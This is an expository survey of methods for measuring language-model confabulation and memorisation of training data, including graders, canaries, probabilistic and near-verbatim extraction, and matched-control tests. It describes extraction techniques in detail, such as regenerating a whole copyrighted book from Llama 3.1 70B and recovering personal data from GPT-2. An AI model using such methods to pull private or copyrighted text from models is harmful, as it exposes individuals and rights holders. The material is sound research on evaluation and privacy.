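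A second limitation is that sampling takes roughly five to ten times as much computation per answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer. It kept much of the accuracy with almost no extra computation. Because the classifier learns to predict disagreement, it should miss the same consistent errors. It also requires access to the model's internal activity.

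### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has also measured confabulation on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT traffic. A grader model with web access extracts claims from each response and looks for errors. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports that in the December 2025 results, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The share of responses containing at least one major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

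A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), gives higher rates from the same OpenAI documentation, reported through the news site Mashable: 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. It adds that GPT-5.2's rate was lower with web browsing, so the lower set of figures probably comes from tests with browsing on. The choice of condition also affects the ranking, because GPT-5.1 has a lower rate than GPT-5 in this set but a higher one in the other.

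A newer method replays real conversations. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes taking users' conversations with GPT-5.5, removing the old model's reply and having GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. A judge model then checks the new replies for several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. From this simulation, OpenAI predicted about 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false reports of finished work. It also predicted some increases, apparently including fabricated facts. OpenAI played these down because fabricated facts were very rare overall and the judge was known to be less precise in that category, with a larger share of its flags mistaken.

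OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the results with real use. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. A true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or as about 7, so the simulation is better at finding large changes than small ones.

OpenAI's other test uses conversations that ChatGPT users flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. The new model answers the same prompts, and OpenAI counts how many responses contain any error and how many repeat the error the user flagged. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains at the fastest and lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol had made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, but was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI was still reporting this test in October, in *GPT-6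 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

OpenAI warns that error rates on this set are far higher than in normal use. Suppose 2% of the old model's 100,000 conversations contain an error, and users flag 5% of those. The set then contains 100 conversations, all with errors, although the model's overall error rate was 2%. The set can't show how the new model would do on the other 99,900. It also underrepresents errors that users are unlikely to notice, such as a plausible but invented detail in a medical answer.

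The selection can also exaggerate progress. If two models are equally reliable overall but make different mistakes, the second will look better on a test set built from the first one's mistakes. Progress on this test is more convincing when the model also improves on ordinary traffic.

Percentage reductions from such tests are hard to interpret without the starting rate. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. The share of claims that were inaccurate could have fallen from 50% to about 31%, or from 5% to about 3%.

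The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives absolute rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". It does not state whether these come from user-flagged conversations, ordinary traffic or something else. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the figures changed on launch day to 2% and 9.4%, and later back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's on the first pair of figures and about a fifth on the second. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run, which is a large margin for a rate of 4.2%. The announcement also reports each model's best result at any reasoning setting, and the system card does not give the number of test questions.

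### How often model graders are wrong

Testers usually check a grader by having people mark the same claims. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that its grader and human reviewers agreed on 75% of claims, and that a manual check of the disagreements suggested the grader was finding errors the people had missed.

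Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates mark more than 120 claims from ten answers to HalluHard's research questions, which took about ten hours.

| Comparison | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader and the people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
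| SAFE and the people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's grader did best on the harder check, but it beat SAFE by only about seven claims and the OpenAI model by about four. It still disagrees with people often enough to affect the results. With search on, 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's research claims failed this check. If the grader disagrees with people on 12% of claims, and every disagreement runs in the same direction, people would have failed as few as about 17% of the claims or as many as about 42%. Some of the disagreements probably cancel out, but a sample from only ten answers can't show how many.

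GPT-5-mini, the model behind this grader, had a hallucination rate of 75.9% when Fan and colleagues tested it on HalluHard without search. It can still grade well, because comparing a claim with a passage is easier than recalling both the claim and its source. The agreement figures are better evidence of how well it grades than its hallucination rate is.

The automated version of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human scores, but a grader can get the total right while misjudging individual claims. If it passes five false claims in every 100 and rejects five true ones, the errors cancel out in the total. Such a grader can still be used to compare models, but someone who wants to delete the false sentences from a particular answer needs a grader that is right about each claim.

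A grader's mistakes also accumulate over long answers, as the model's do. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently, it will flag about 18% of entirely correct 20-claim answers. A developer that reports errors in 6% of responses therefore needs a grader that wrongly rejects far fewer than 1% of true claims, or a person who reviews each flagged response.

### Artificial worlds with known facts

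*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids model graders by testing models in environments where software records every fact. In one kind, a character moves through a grid of rooms containing keys, doors, fires and floods. Another kind uses chess positions, and a third uses records of an AI agent working at a command line. The model receives some or all of this information and answers questions such as how many keys are in a room or whether a move would be legal. A program then checks each answer against the recorded state.

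The tester can also change one thing at a time. An agent asked where a configuration file is may answer correctly after seeing a full list of files, invent a location after seeing half the list, and give a third answer if an outdated log contradicts the list. In ordinary data these conditions occur together, so the tester cannot tell which one caused the error. HalluWorld also specifies which source the model should trust when two conflict. If a notice in a grid room contradicts what the character has seen, what the character saw takes priority.

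On the grid questions, GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate, at 5.0%. It was wrong on only 0.4% of questions about what was directly visible, but on 25.3% of those that required predicting the effect of an action. Kimi K2.6 was wrong on 9.3% of questions overall, but on 47.4% of those about effects. Extra reasoning did not reliably reduce errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall error rate of 5.9% without it and 6.4% with it.

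The error rate also depended on the format of the input. GPT-5.5's error rate was 1.1% with a structured list of objects, 3.1% with a map drawn in text characters, and 21.3% with a prompt that combined both formats with earlier observations, although this last condition also tests memory of past events.

Whether all these errors are confabulations depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues count any claim that contradicts the artificial world. Fan and colleagues would exclude a mistake in working out where a flood will spread, because they treat reasoning errors as a separate problem. NIST's definition includes that mistake if the model states the answer confidently. Liu and colleagues publish results for each type of question, so readers can set aside the types that don't fit the definition they are using.

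The test marks answers exactly, but its questions have short, fixed answers, so it can't measure how a model writes a long reply. Results from the simplest worlds also may not carry over to realistic ones. On the grid, GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 0.1% of the questions about whether it had enough information to answer. But in the command-line tests, which use real software tasks, Liu and colleagues found that models still had difficulty knowing when to abstain.

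## Testing whether a model reproduces its training data

The standard test for memorisation checks whether a model can continue a passage from its training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage as a prefix, then compares its output with the remaining 50 tokens, the suffix. With greedy decoding the model produces a single continuation, and the passage counts as extractable only if all 50 tokens match. Repeating this for thousands of passages gives an extraction rate, the share that are extractable.

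The suffix has to be long because a model can often predict a short one without having memorised it. For example, any competent model will complete "I look forward to hearing" with "from you", whether or not it was trained on the letter being tested.

The test suits base models, which continue whatever text they receive. Chat software puts a marker between the user's message and the model's reply, so the suffix no longer directly follows the prefix. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that adding this formatting substantially lowered measured memorisation for every model and prefix length tested. A low rate from a chat-formatted test may therefore reflect the format more than the model's weights.

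### Planted strings and the GPT-2 study

An earlier method measures how strongly a model memorises text that the developer has planted. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added made-up strings, called canaries, to a model's training data. A canary might read "The access code is 4071", with digits chosen at random. Nothing else in the data helps to predict the digits, so if the trained model favours the right code, it has memorised the string. The tester ranks every possible code by the probability the model gives it and calculates

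exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

Among the 10,000 possible four-digit codes, a planted code that ranks first has an exposure of about 13.3, while one that ranks 5,000th, about the rank expected by chance, has an exposure of 1. Carlini and colleagues used the method on Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails.

Exposure can detect memorisation that is too weak for extraction. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that even a code that ranks first may not appear under greedy decoding, so testers have to measure recovery separately. The study also found that results vary with how the secret appears in the training data and in the test prompt. The method's main limitation is that only someone who controls the training data can plant a canary.

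*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which recovered phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, looked for real training data instead. The researchers had the model generate text, used software to pick out passages it might have memorised, and reviewed these by hand. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that the earlier study recovered 600 training examples. This proved that extraction works on a real model, but a count of successes does not show what share of the training data a model has memorised. The prefix–suffix test can estimate that share because it starts from a sample of known training passages.

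### What greedy decoding misses

A test that uses greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model is quite likely to produce, because a single departure from the original can change the text that follows. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of one suffix because each was the model's most probable choice. The 37th was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different token and did not return to the original text. With the correct 37th token, it would have reproduced the rest of the suffix exactly. When sampling, the model had a 16.2% probability of generating the whole suffix.

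Hayes and colleagues propose reporting that probability instead of a yes or no, an approach known as probabilistic extraction. If a suffix has a generation probability of q, the number of attempts needed to see it at least once with probability p is

n ≥ log(1 − p)/log(1 − q)

A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the model has a probability of at least p of producing its suffix at least once in n attempts. For the Pythia suffix, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of success.

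Greedy decoding can also make extraction look easier than it is for ordinary users. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a suffix has a probability of 0.9. Each is then the most probable token at its step, because the alternatives share the remaining 0.1, and greedy decoding returns the suffix on the first attempt. But the suffix's generation probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so someone using a product that samples would need about 580 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If each token had a probability of 0.99, four attempts would be enough.

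The tester can calculate q without making those attempts, because the model can process the prefix and the real suffix together in one pass, which gives all the token probabilities needed. This takes no more computation than the greedy test. To check the calculation, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the formula.

They then tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from their training data, taken from the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. The greedy extraction rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 1.3%, but it rose to 9.0% when they allowed enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 3.1% to 16.1%. When they required a 99.9% chance of success, it took about 170 attempts per passage to match the smaller model's greedy rate. The greedy test therefore understates what a persistent attacker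 could extract, but overstates what someone who asks once is likely to see.

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B in the greedy test, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate in the probabilistic test at every number of attempts.

Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values for n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. An attacker looking for a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one success in a thousand attempts may do harm. Cooper and colleagues, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, define "extractable" more strictly, as memorised text that a model is nearly certain to output within a realistic number of attempts.

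### Counting near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test does not count a passage as reproduced if a single comma differs, although most readers would still call the output a copy. Near-verbatim tests allow a small, stated number of changes. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the original.

Accepting near-verbatim matches is easy with greedy decoding, which gives only one output to compare, but much harder with probabilistic extraction, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix already gives more than a trillion variants. Sampling avoids listing them, but needs about 100,000 continuations per passage to estimate a probability of 0.1% reliably.

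In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation required to about that of generating 20 samples. They use beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once. At each step, the search extends 20 partial continuations with each one's 40 most probable next tokens, and keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800 candidates. After the 50th token, it keeps all 800, selects those within five edits of the real suffix, and adds up their probabilities. The total is a minimum because the search may have discarded other near-verbatim variants.

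The shortcut works because memorised text contains few improbable tokens. For a 50-token continuation to have a generation probability of at least 0.1%, its tokens need an average probability of about 0.87 (a geometric mean), and no more than three of them can be as low as 0.1. Such a continuation stays close to the model's top choices throughout, which beam search explores. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the method's minimum was 89% of the estimate that Cooper and colleagues obtained from 10,000 samples.

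They compared four versions of the test on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. The table gives the share of passages each version counted as extracted.

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Generation probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test, in the top left cell, found fewer than a quarter as many passages as the most inclusive test. Rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text that could not have been in OLMo 2's training data, so ordinary predictability does not explain the difference. Users would encounter these passages less often than the 2.57% rate suggests, because a suffix with a probability of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

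The gap between exact and near-verbatim extraction grew with model size. In *The Great Gatsby*, 76 passages passed only the near-verbatim version of the probabilistic test for Llama 2 7B, compared with 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact suffix had a probability of zero under the sampling rule, which considers only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest the model may have trained on several editions of the novel. A tester who requires an exact match to one edition could therefore miss text the model memorised from another.

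### Testing 200 books one at a time

Copyright disputes usually concern particular works, so *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measured memorisation book by book. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

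For each book, their software tested a new 100-token passage every 10 characters, or about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. It counted a passage's suffix as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%. The main result for each book was its coverage, the share of its characters that fell within at least one extracted suffix.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, coverage was below 2% for more than half of the 200 books. However, its coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% for *The Alchemist*. Similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Qwen had coverage of about 4% and 6% for *The Alchemist*.

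The next table shows how coverage changes as the required generation probability rises. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
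| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not reliably indicate how much of it a model has memorised. Coverage also depends on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

The tester supplies genuine text before every suffix, so high coverage does not mean that a user could obtain the book. The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment, giving Llama 3.1 70B only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the opening of *Harry Potter*. They used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time and fed the output back in as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their software inserted the next chapter heading each time. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page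 book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They chose the book because the model had memorised it so thoroughly, and they describe the result as an extreme case.

### How an average conceals a memorised book

In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. If all the books were the same length, the model could have memorised 1,200 books completely and nothing else, or 0.6% of every book. The average does not distinguish between these cases, although complete memorisation would matter a great deal to the affected authors.

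A random sample of passages is also unlikely to include the book that someone is worried about. With 10,000 passages drawn from 200,000 books of equal length, the chance of testing any passage from a given book is about 5%, so a publisher who wants to know whether a model has memorised a particular book has to test passages from that book.

### Memorisation rates in model reports

For several years, Google published memorisation rates for its new models. *Gemma* (2024), its report on the first Gemma open-weight models, shows how much these rates depend on the text sampled. Gemma's rate was much lower than that of Google's older PaLM models when the text was chosen by the method used for PaLM, but that text overlapped little with Gemma's training data. In a second estimate, for Gemma's own training data, the two had comparable rates.

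*Gemma 2* (2024) reported memorisation rates below 0.1%, with more memorisation of code, wikis and scientific text than of other sources. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) used 50-token prefixes and suffixes and also counted outputs within an edit distance of 10%. It found roughly 24 times as much approximate as exact memorisation, so counting only exact matches would have missed nearly all of it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described a downward trend in memorisation across Google's large models. Neither 2025 report found personal information in the memorised output. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also gives an extraction rate, and Hayes and colleagues cite the report as an example of reliance on greedy decoding.

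Google did not continue the series for its latest open-weight models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation", but gives no memorisation rate, so readers cannot tell how well the filtering worked.

More recent figures come mainly from smaller or fully open projects. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (June 2026) comes closest to the standard test. It prompted OLMo 3 32B with prefixes from about 1,000 training passages and generated ten continuations for each. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens in 1.28% of continuations (95% interval 0.67% to 1.98%), and at least once for 1.8% of passages. Passages reproduced at least once appeared in about seven of the ten continuations on average, so further attempts added little. Two other open models, Comma and DFM, had rates between 1.04% and 2.15%, depending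 on the training data. All three models reproduced far less in response to ordinary requests.

*Mimir* (2026), an August report on a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, gives memorisation as a share of the training documents searched. Its developers prompted the model with 500 prefixes from each of four data sources and searched for the output in about 141 million training documents. They found matches of 50 tokens or more in 847 documents, or 0.0006% of the total. Nearly all the documents searched supplied no prefix, and OLMo 3's 1.28% is a share of continuations, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which model memorises more. Many of the longer matches in two of the sources were number sequences, formulas and code, which carry less privacy risk than a person's details.

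Other developers give the model half of a document and ask for the rest. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did this with 965 training documents and found little overlap on average. An Estonian medical text was an exception, with a moderately high similarity score of 47 out of 100. It had appeared several times in the training data, including in translation. *Fine PT-PT Web* (September 2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese text, counted how many consecutive words the model AMALIA reproduced from the start of the second half. AMALIA reproduced about as many as EuroLLM, the model it was built from. AMALIA's developers concluded that further training on the Portuguese collection had added little memorisation.

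*Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models, used a version of the planted-string method. The developers added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, to the training data up to 128 times each. They then scored 500-token suffixes by how much of the original appeared in the output in the same order. The average score was about 0.18 for both planted and unplanted Gutenberg passages. For comparison, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most passages it had seen 128 times.

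The Apertus developers attribute the difference to a training method called goldfish loss, which skips some tokens in each passage to keep the model from learning the complete sequence. It skips the same tokens each time the passage appears, but a different line break can change which ones it skips. A model that sees several versions of a passage may therefore learn all of it. Of the 10,672 passages tested, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all 22 came from works that exist in many versions online, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution.

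In long tests with greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model tended to fall into repetitive loops, which can lower the score even if the model has memorised the passage. Its developers repeated the test with sampling, which removed most of the repetition, and the scores stayed at the same level.

### Testing with less access

The full procedure requires passages from the training data and the model's token probabilities. A tester can get both for OLMo, but most open-weight models come without their training data. A tester can still calculate these models' generation probabilities for texts that the developer probably used. The book study did this with DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models and treated a high probability for a long, distinctive suffix as evidence that the text was in the training data. However, the model may have learned the suffix from a source other than the book.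 Seven models from different developers had memorised the same two stretches of *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear on many websites.

Some services reveal only the text that a model generates, so the tester has to sample repeatedly. If 1,000 attempts with one prefix produce no copy of the suffix, the 95% upper bound on the probability of generating it is about 0.3%, for that prefix and those settings only. Making 1,000 attempts for each of the 27,000 overlapping passages in *The Great Gatsby* would take 27 million requests. A tester with a limited budget can choose a few passages in advance, such as the opening page and the most widely quoted lines. The result applies to those passages and probably overstates how much of the whole book the model has memorised.

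Researchers can still use the GPT-2 approach when the training data is unknown and they have no particular text to test. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* extended it to nine models without fully public training data, replacing most of the manual checking with an automated search for the output in a large collection of web text. This can find memorised passages that nobody thought to test. It will miss any that are absent from the collection, including passages from private documents, so it gives a minimum estimate of how much a model has memorised.

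## Telling memorisation from predictable text

A chatbot told to "Repeat after me" can output a training sequence word for word just by copying the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct this kind of instruction with the first 50 tokens of 6,000 Wikipedia entries. Half of the entries came from the model's training data, and half appeared after its training cutoff. The model repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the others. Anyone who saw only the first figure could mistake it for a very high extraction rate.

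The researchers who extracted text from GPT-2 in 2020 noticed this problem and avoided it by using only short prompts. They still got many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated over and over, which a model can continue whether or not it has memorised them.

Less obvious procedures can fail in the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) count a quotation as memorised if software can find a shorter prompt that produces it. Cooper and colleagues ran a modified version of this test on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ends. The second prompt contained several words from the remark, including "worst"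 and "scenario". Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this test doesn't prove that it did.

### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

Cooper and colleagues propose comparing candidates, which are passages known or suspected to be in the training data, with controls, which are similar passages that the model can't have seen. The tester runs the same procedure on both. The controls' scores measure how well the model can do by ordinary prediction, so a candidate counts as memorised only if it scores higher than nearly all the controls. Prompts that give away the answer, such as "Repeat after me" followed by the passage, raise the scores of both groups, so the tester needs no special rule against them.

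The score is usually the generation probability of the suffix. For each candidate, the tester calculates a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate)/(N + 1)

where N is the number of controls. If 3 of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is (1 + 3)/1,000, or 0.004.

If the model never saw the candidate, and the candidate is otherwise just like the controls, the candidate's score is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being in the top four. The 1 in the formula counts the candidate itself.

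The tester chooses a false-positive rate in advance and claims memorisation if p is no higher than that rate. A p-value of 0.004 supports a claim at a rate of 1% but not at 0.1%, where the candidate would have to beat all 999 controls. Since p cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1), a stricter test needs more controls. A high p-value, like a failed extraction, doesn't show that the model has not memorised the passage.

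The chosen rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the true rate for one particular set will usually be between about 0.03% and 0.2%.

The false-claim rate also applies to each passage separately. A tester who checks 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1% should expect about five false claims. Limiting the chance of any false claim among them to 0.1% would take about five million controls under the simplest correction for multiple tests. A tester who wants to publish a list of memorised passages could instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false claims on the list.

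This test assumes that an unseen candidate's score would differ from the controls' scores only by chance. The tester should therefore take controls from the same kind of source as the candidates, in the same format and of the same length. If the controls are harder to predict for reasons other than being unseen, the threshold will be too low and the test will report too much memorisation. New documents often quote old ones, so some controls can easily contain text that the model did see. The threshold will then be too high and the test will report too little.

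Some texts have no close match. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use recent mysteries by other writers and state that the comparison is looser.

### Short and long suffixes on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the OLMo 2 32B base model, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends. Their 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding.

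| Suffix length | Training suffixes reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of those reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The false-positive floor is the p-value of any passage that the model reproduces, so a floor of 1.84% means that it reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls. Ordinary prediction could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions, although the comparison can't show which ones. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one control, which contained text from before the cutoff, so even the 5% in the table is too high. With single-token suffixes, it correctly continued 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

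A tester who uses generation probabilities can choose the false-positive rate, which greedy decoding does not allow. At a rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found that 1.06% of training passages counted as memorised with 10-token suffixes and 2.64% with 50-token suffixes. The model reproduces long suffixes less often, but they need a much lower probability to count as evidence.

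A few bad controls can greatly change the measured rate. At the strictest setting, where a training passage had to beat every control, removing 12 controls that contained older text raised the rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The difference in dates may bias the result the other way, making the false-positive floor too low. Entries from 2024 may describe people and events absent from OLMo 2's training data, which would make them harder to predict than older entries. Cooper and colleagues concede that some mismatch can remain however carefully a tester chooses controls.

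Matched comparisons also help to explain why larger models have higher extraction rates. Some of the increase could arise because larger models predict all text better. With the older text removed from the controls and a different sampling rule, the adjusted extraction rate at a false-positive rate of 1% was 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 9.1% for the 13-billion and 11.4% for the 32-billion, so better prediction doesn't explain the whole increase. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the two larger models both had an adjusted rate of 3.7%.

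### Comparing a book with a later one by the same author

To test whole books, Cooper and colleagues chose four from the Books3 collection, which Meta used to train Llama 3.1. They paired each with a book by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would generate each 50-token suffix, using the same overlapping passages as in the study of 200 books.

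The conformal test does not apply because neighbouring passages share most of their text and so are not independent samples. The threshold is instead the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. This threshold has no stated false-positive rate.

The researchers first removed quotations from older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and a single famous line could have pushed the threshold close to 1. They used an AI model to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person verified each quotation before removing it.

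| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Share of the book above the threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | not given |

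The thresholds are tiny because each is a product of 50 probabilities. If a model gives each of the 50 tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.38, the whole suffix has a probability of about 10⁻²¹. A passage just above that threshold is still very unlikely to appear in any one answer, but it is more likely than anything in the later book.

Only one passage from *Killer Instinct* exceeded the threshold, although the book was in the training data. The test therefore doesn't simply flag every older book.

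However, each threshold depends on one passage in one book, and a different recent Dan Brown novel might have contained a more predictable passage. The last column partly addresses this concern. Even if the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* should have been 100,000 times higher, the model would still have memorised more than half of the book.

### Memorised but not extractable

A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore define a passage as extractably memorised only if it meets two conditions:

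- its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison
- a fixed procedure has a high chance, such as 95%, of generating it within a realistic number of queries

"I look forward to hearing from you" could meet only the second condition, while much of *The Da Vinci Code* meets only the first. By the matched test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% could be extracted verbatim within 100,000 queries per suffix, or 18.7% if up to five token edits were allowed.

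The limit is only an illustration, and a different one would give a different share. The procedure doesn't have to be random sampling either. With about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, beam search recovered verbatim text, covering 1.8% of the book, that sampling could not reliably produce in 100,000 attempts. The difficulty of extraction may also matter for copyright, since Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy in a model only if extraction is straightforward.

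### Completing text after its removal from the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model must have seen a passage to complete it. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and found 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

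The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter, which also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%.

A second experiment used texts too recent for the models to have seen, such as part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. The researchers made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text by cutting it into pieces, replacing tokens with random ones, or switching letters between upper and lower case. Training on the cut pieces worked poorly, but after a little training on copies damaged in the other two ways, many models could reproduce the original. Even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters did so when about half the tokens in each copy were random. The Apertus developers found a similar weakness in goldfish loss.

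Morris and colleagues also argue that output alone does not prove memorisation. For example, a model can correctly add two numbers without having seen that sum before. As evidence, they report that models trained on large deduplicated datasets completed unseen text about as often as training text. They measure memorisation in bits by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If both models can work out a sum, the sum doesn't count as memorised.

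### Near-duplicates and what remains disputed

Cooper and colleagues reply that a model has seen a passage if it trained on a near-duplicate, such as a copy with different punctuation. They object that neither team removed near-duplicates from the text it treated as unseen. If a model completes a deleted line from the US Constitution, it may have memorised the line from one of many other versions. They add that when one procedure fails to separate training text from unseen text, another may still succeed.

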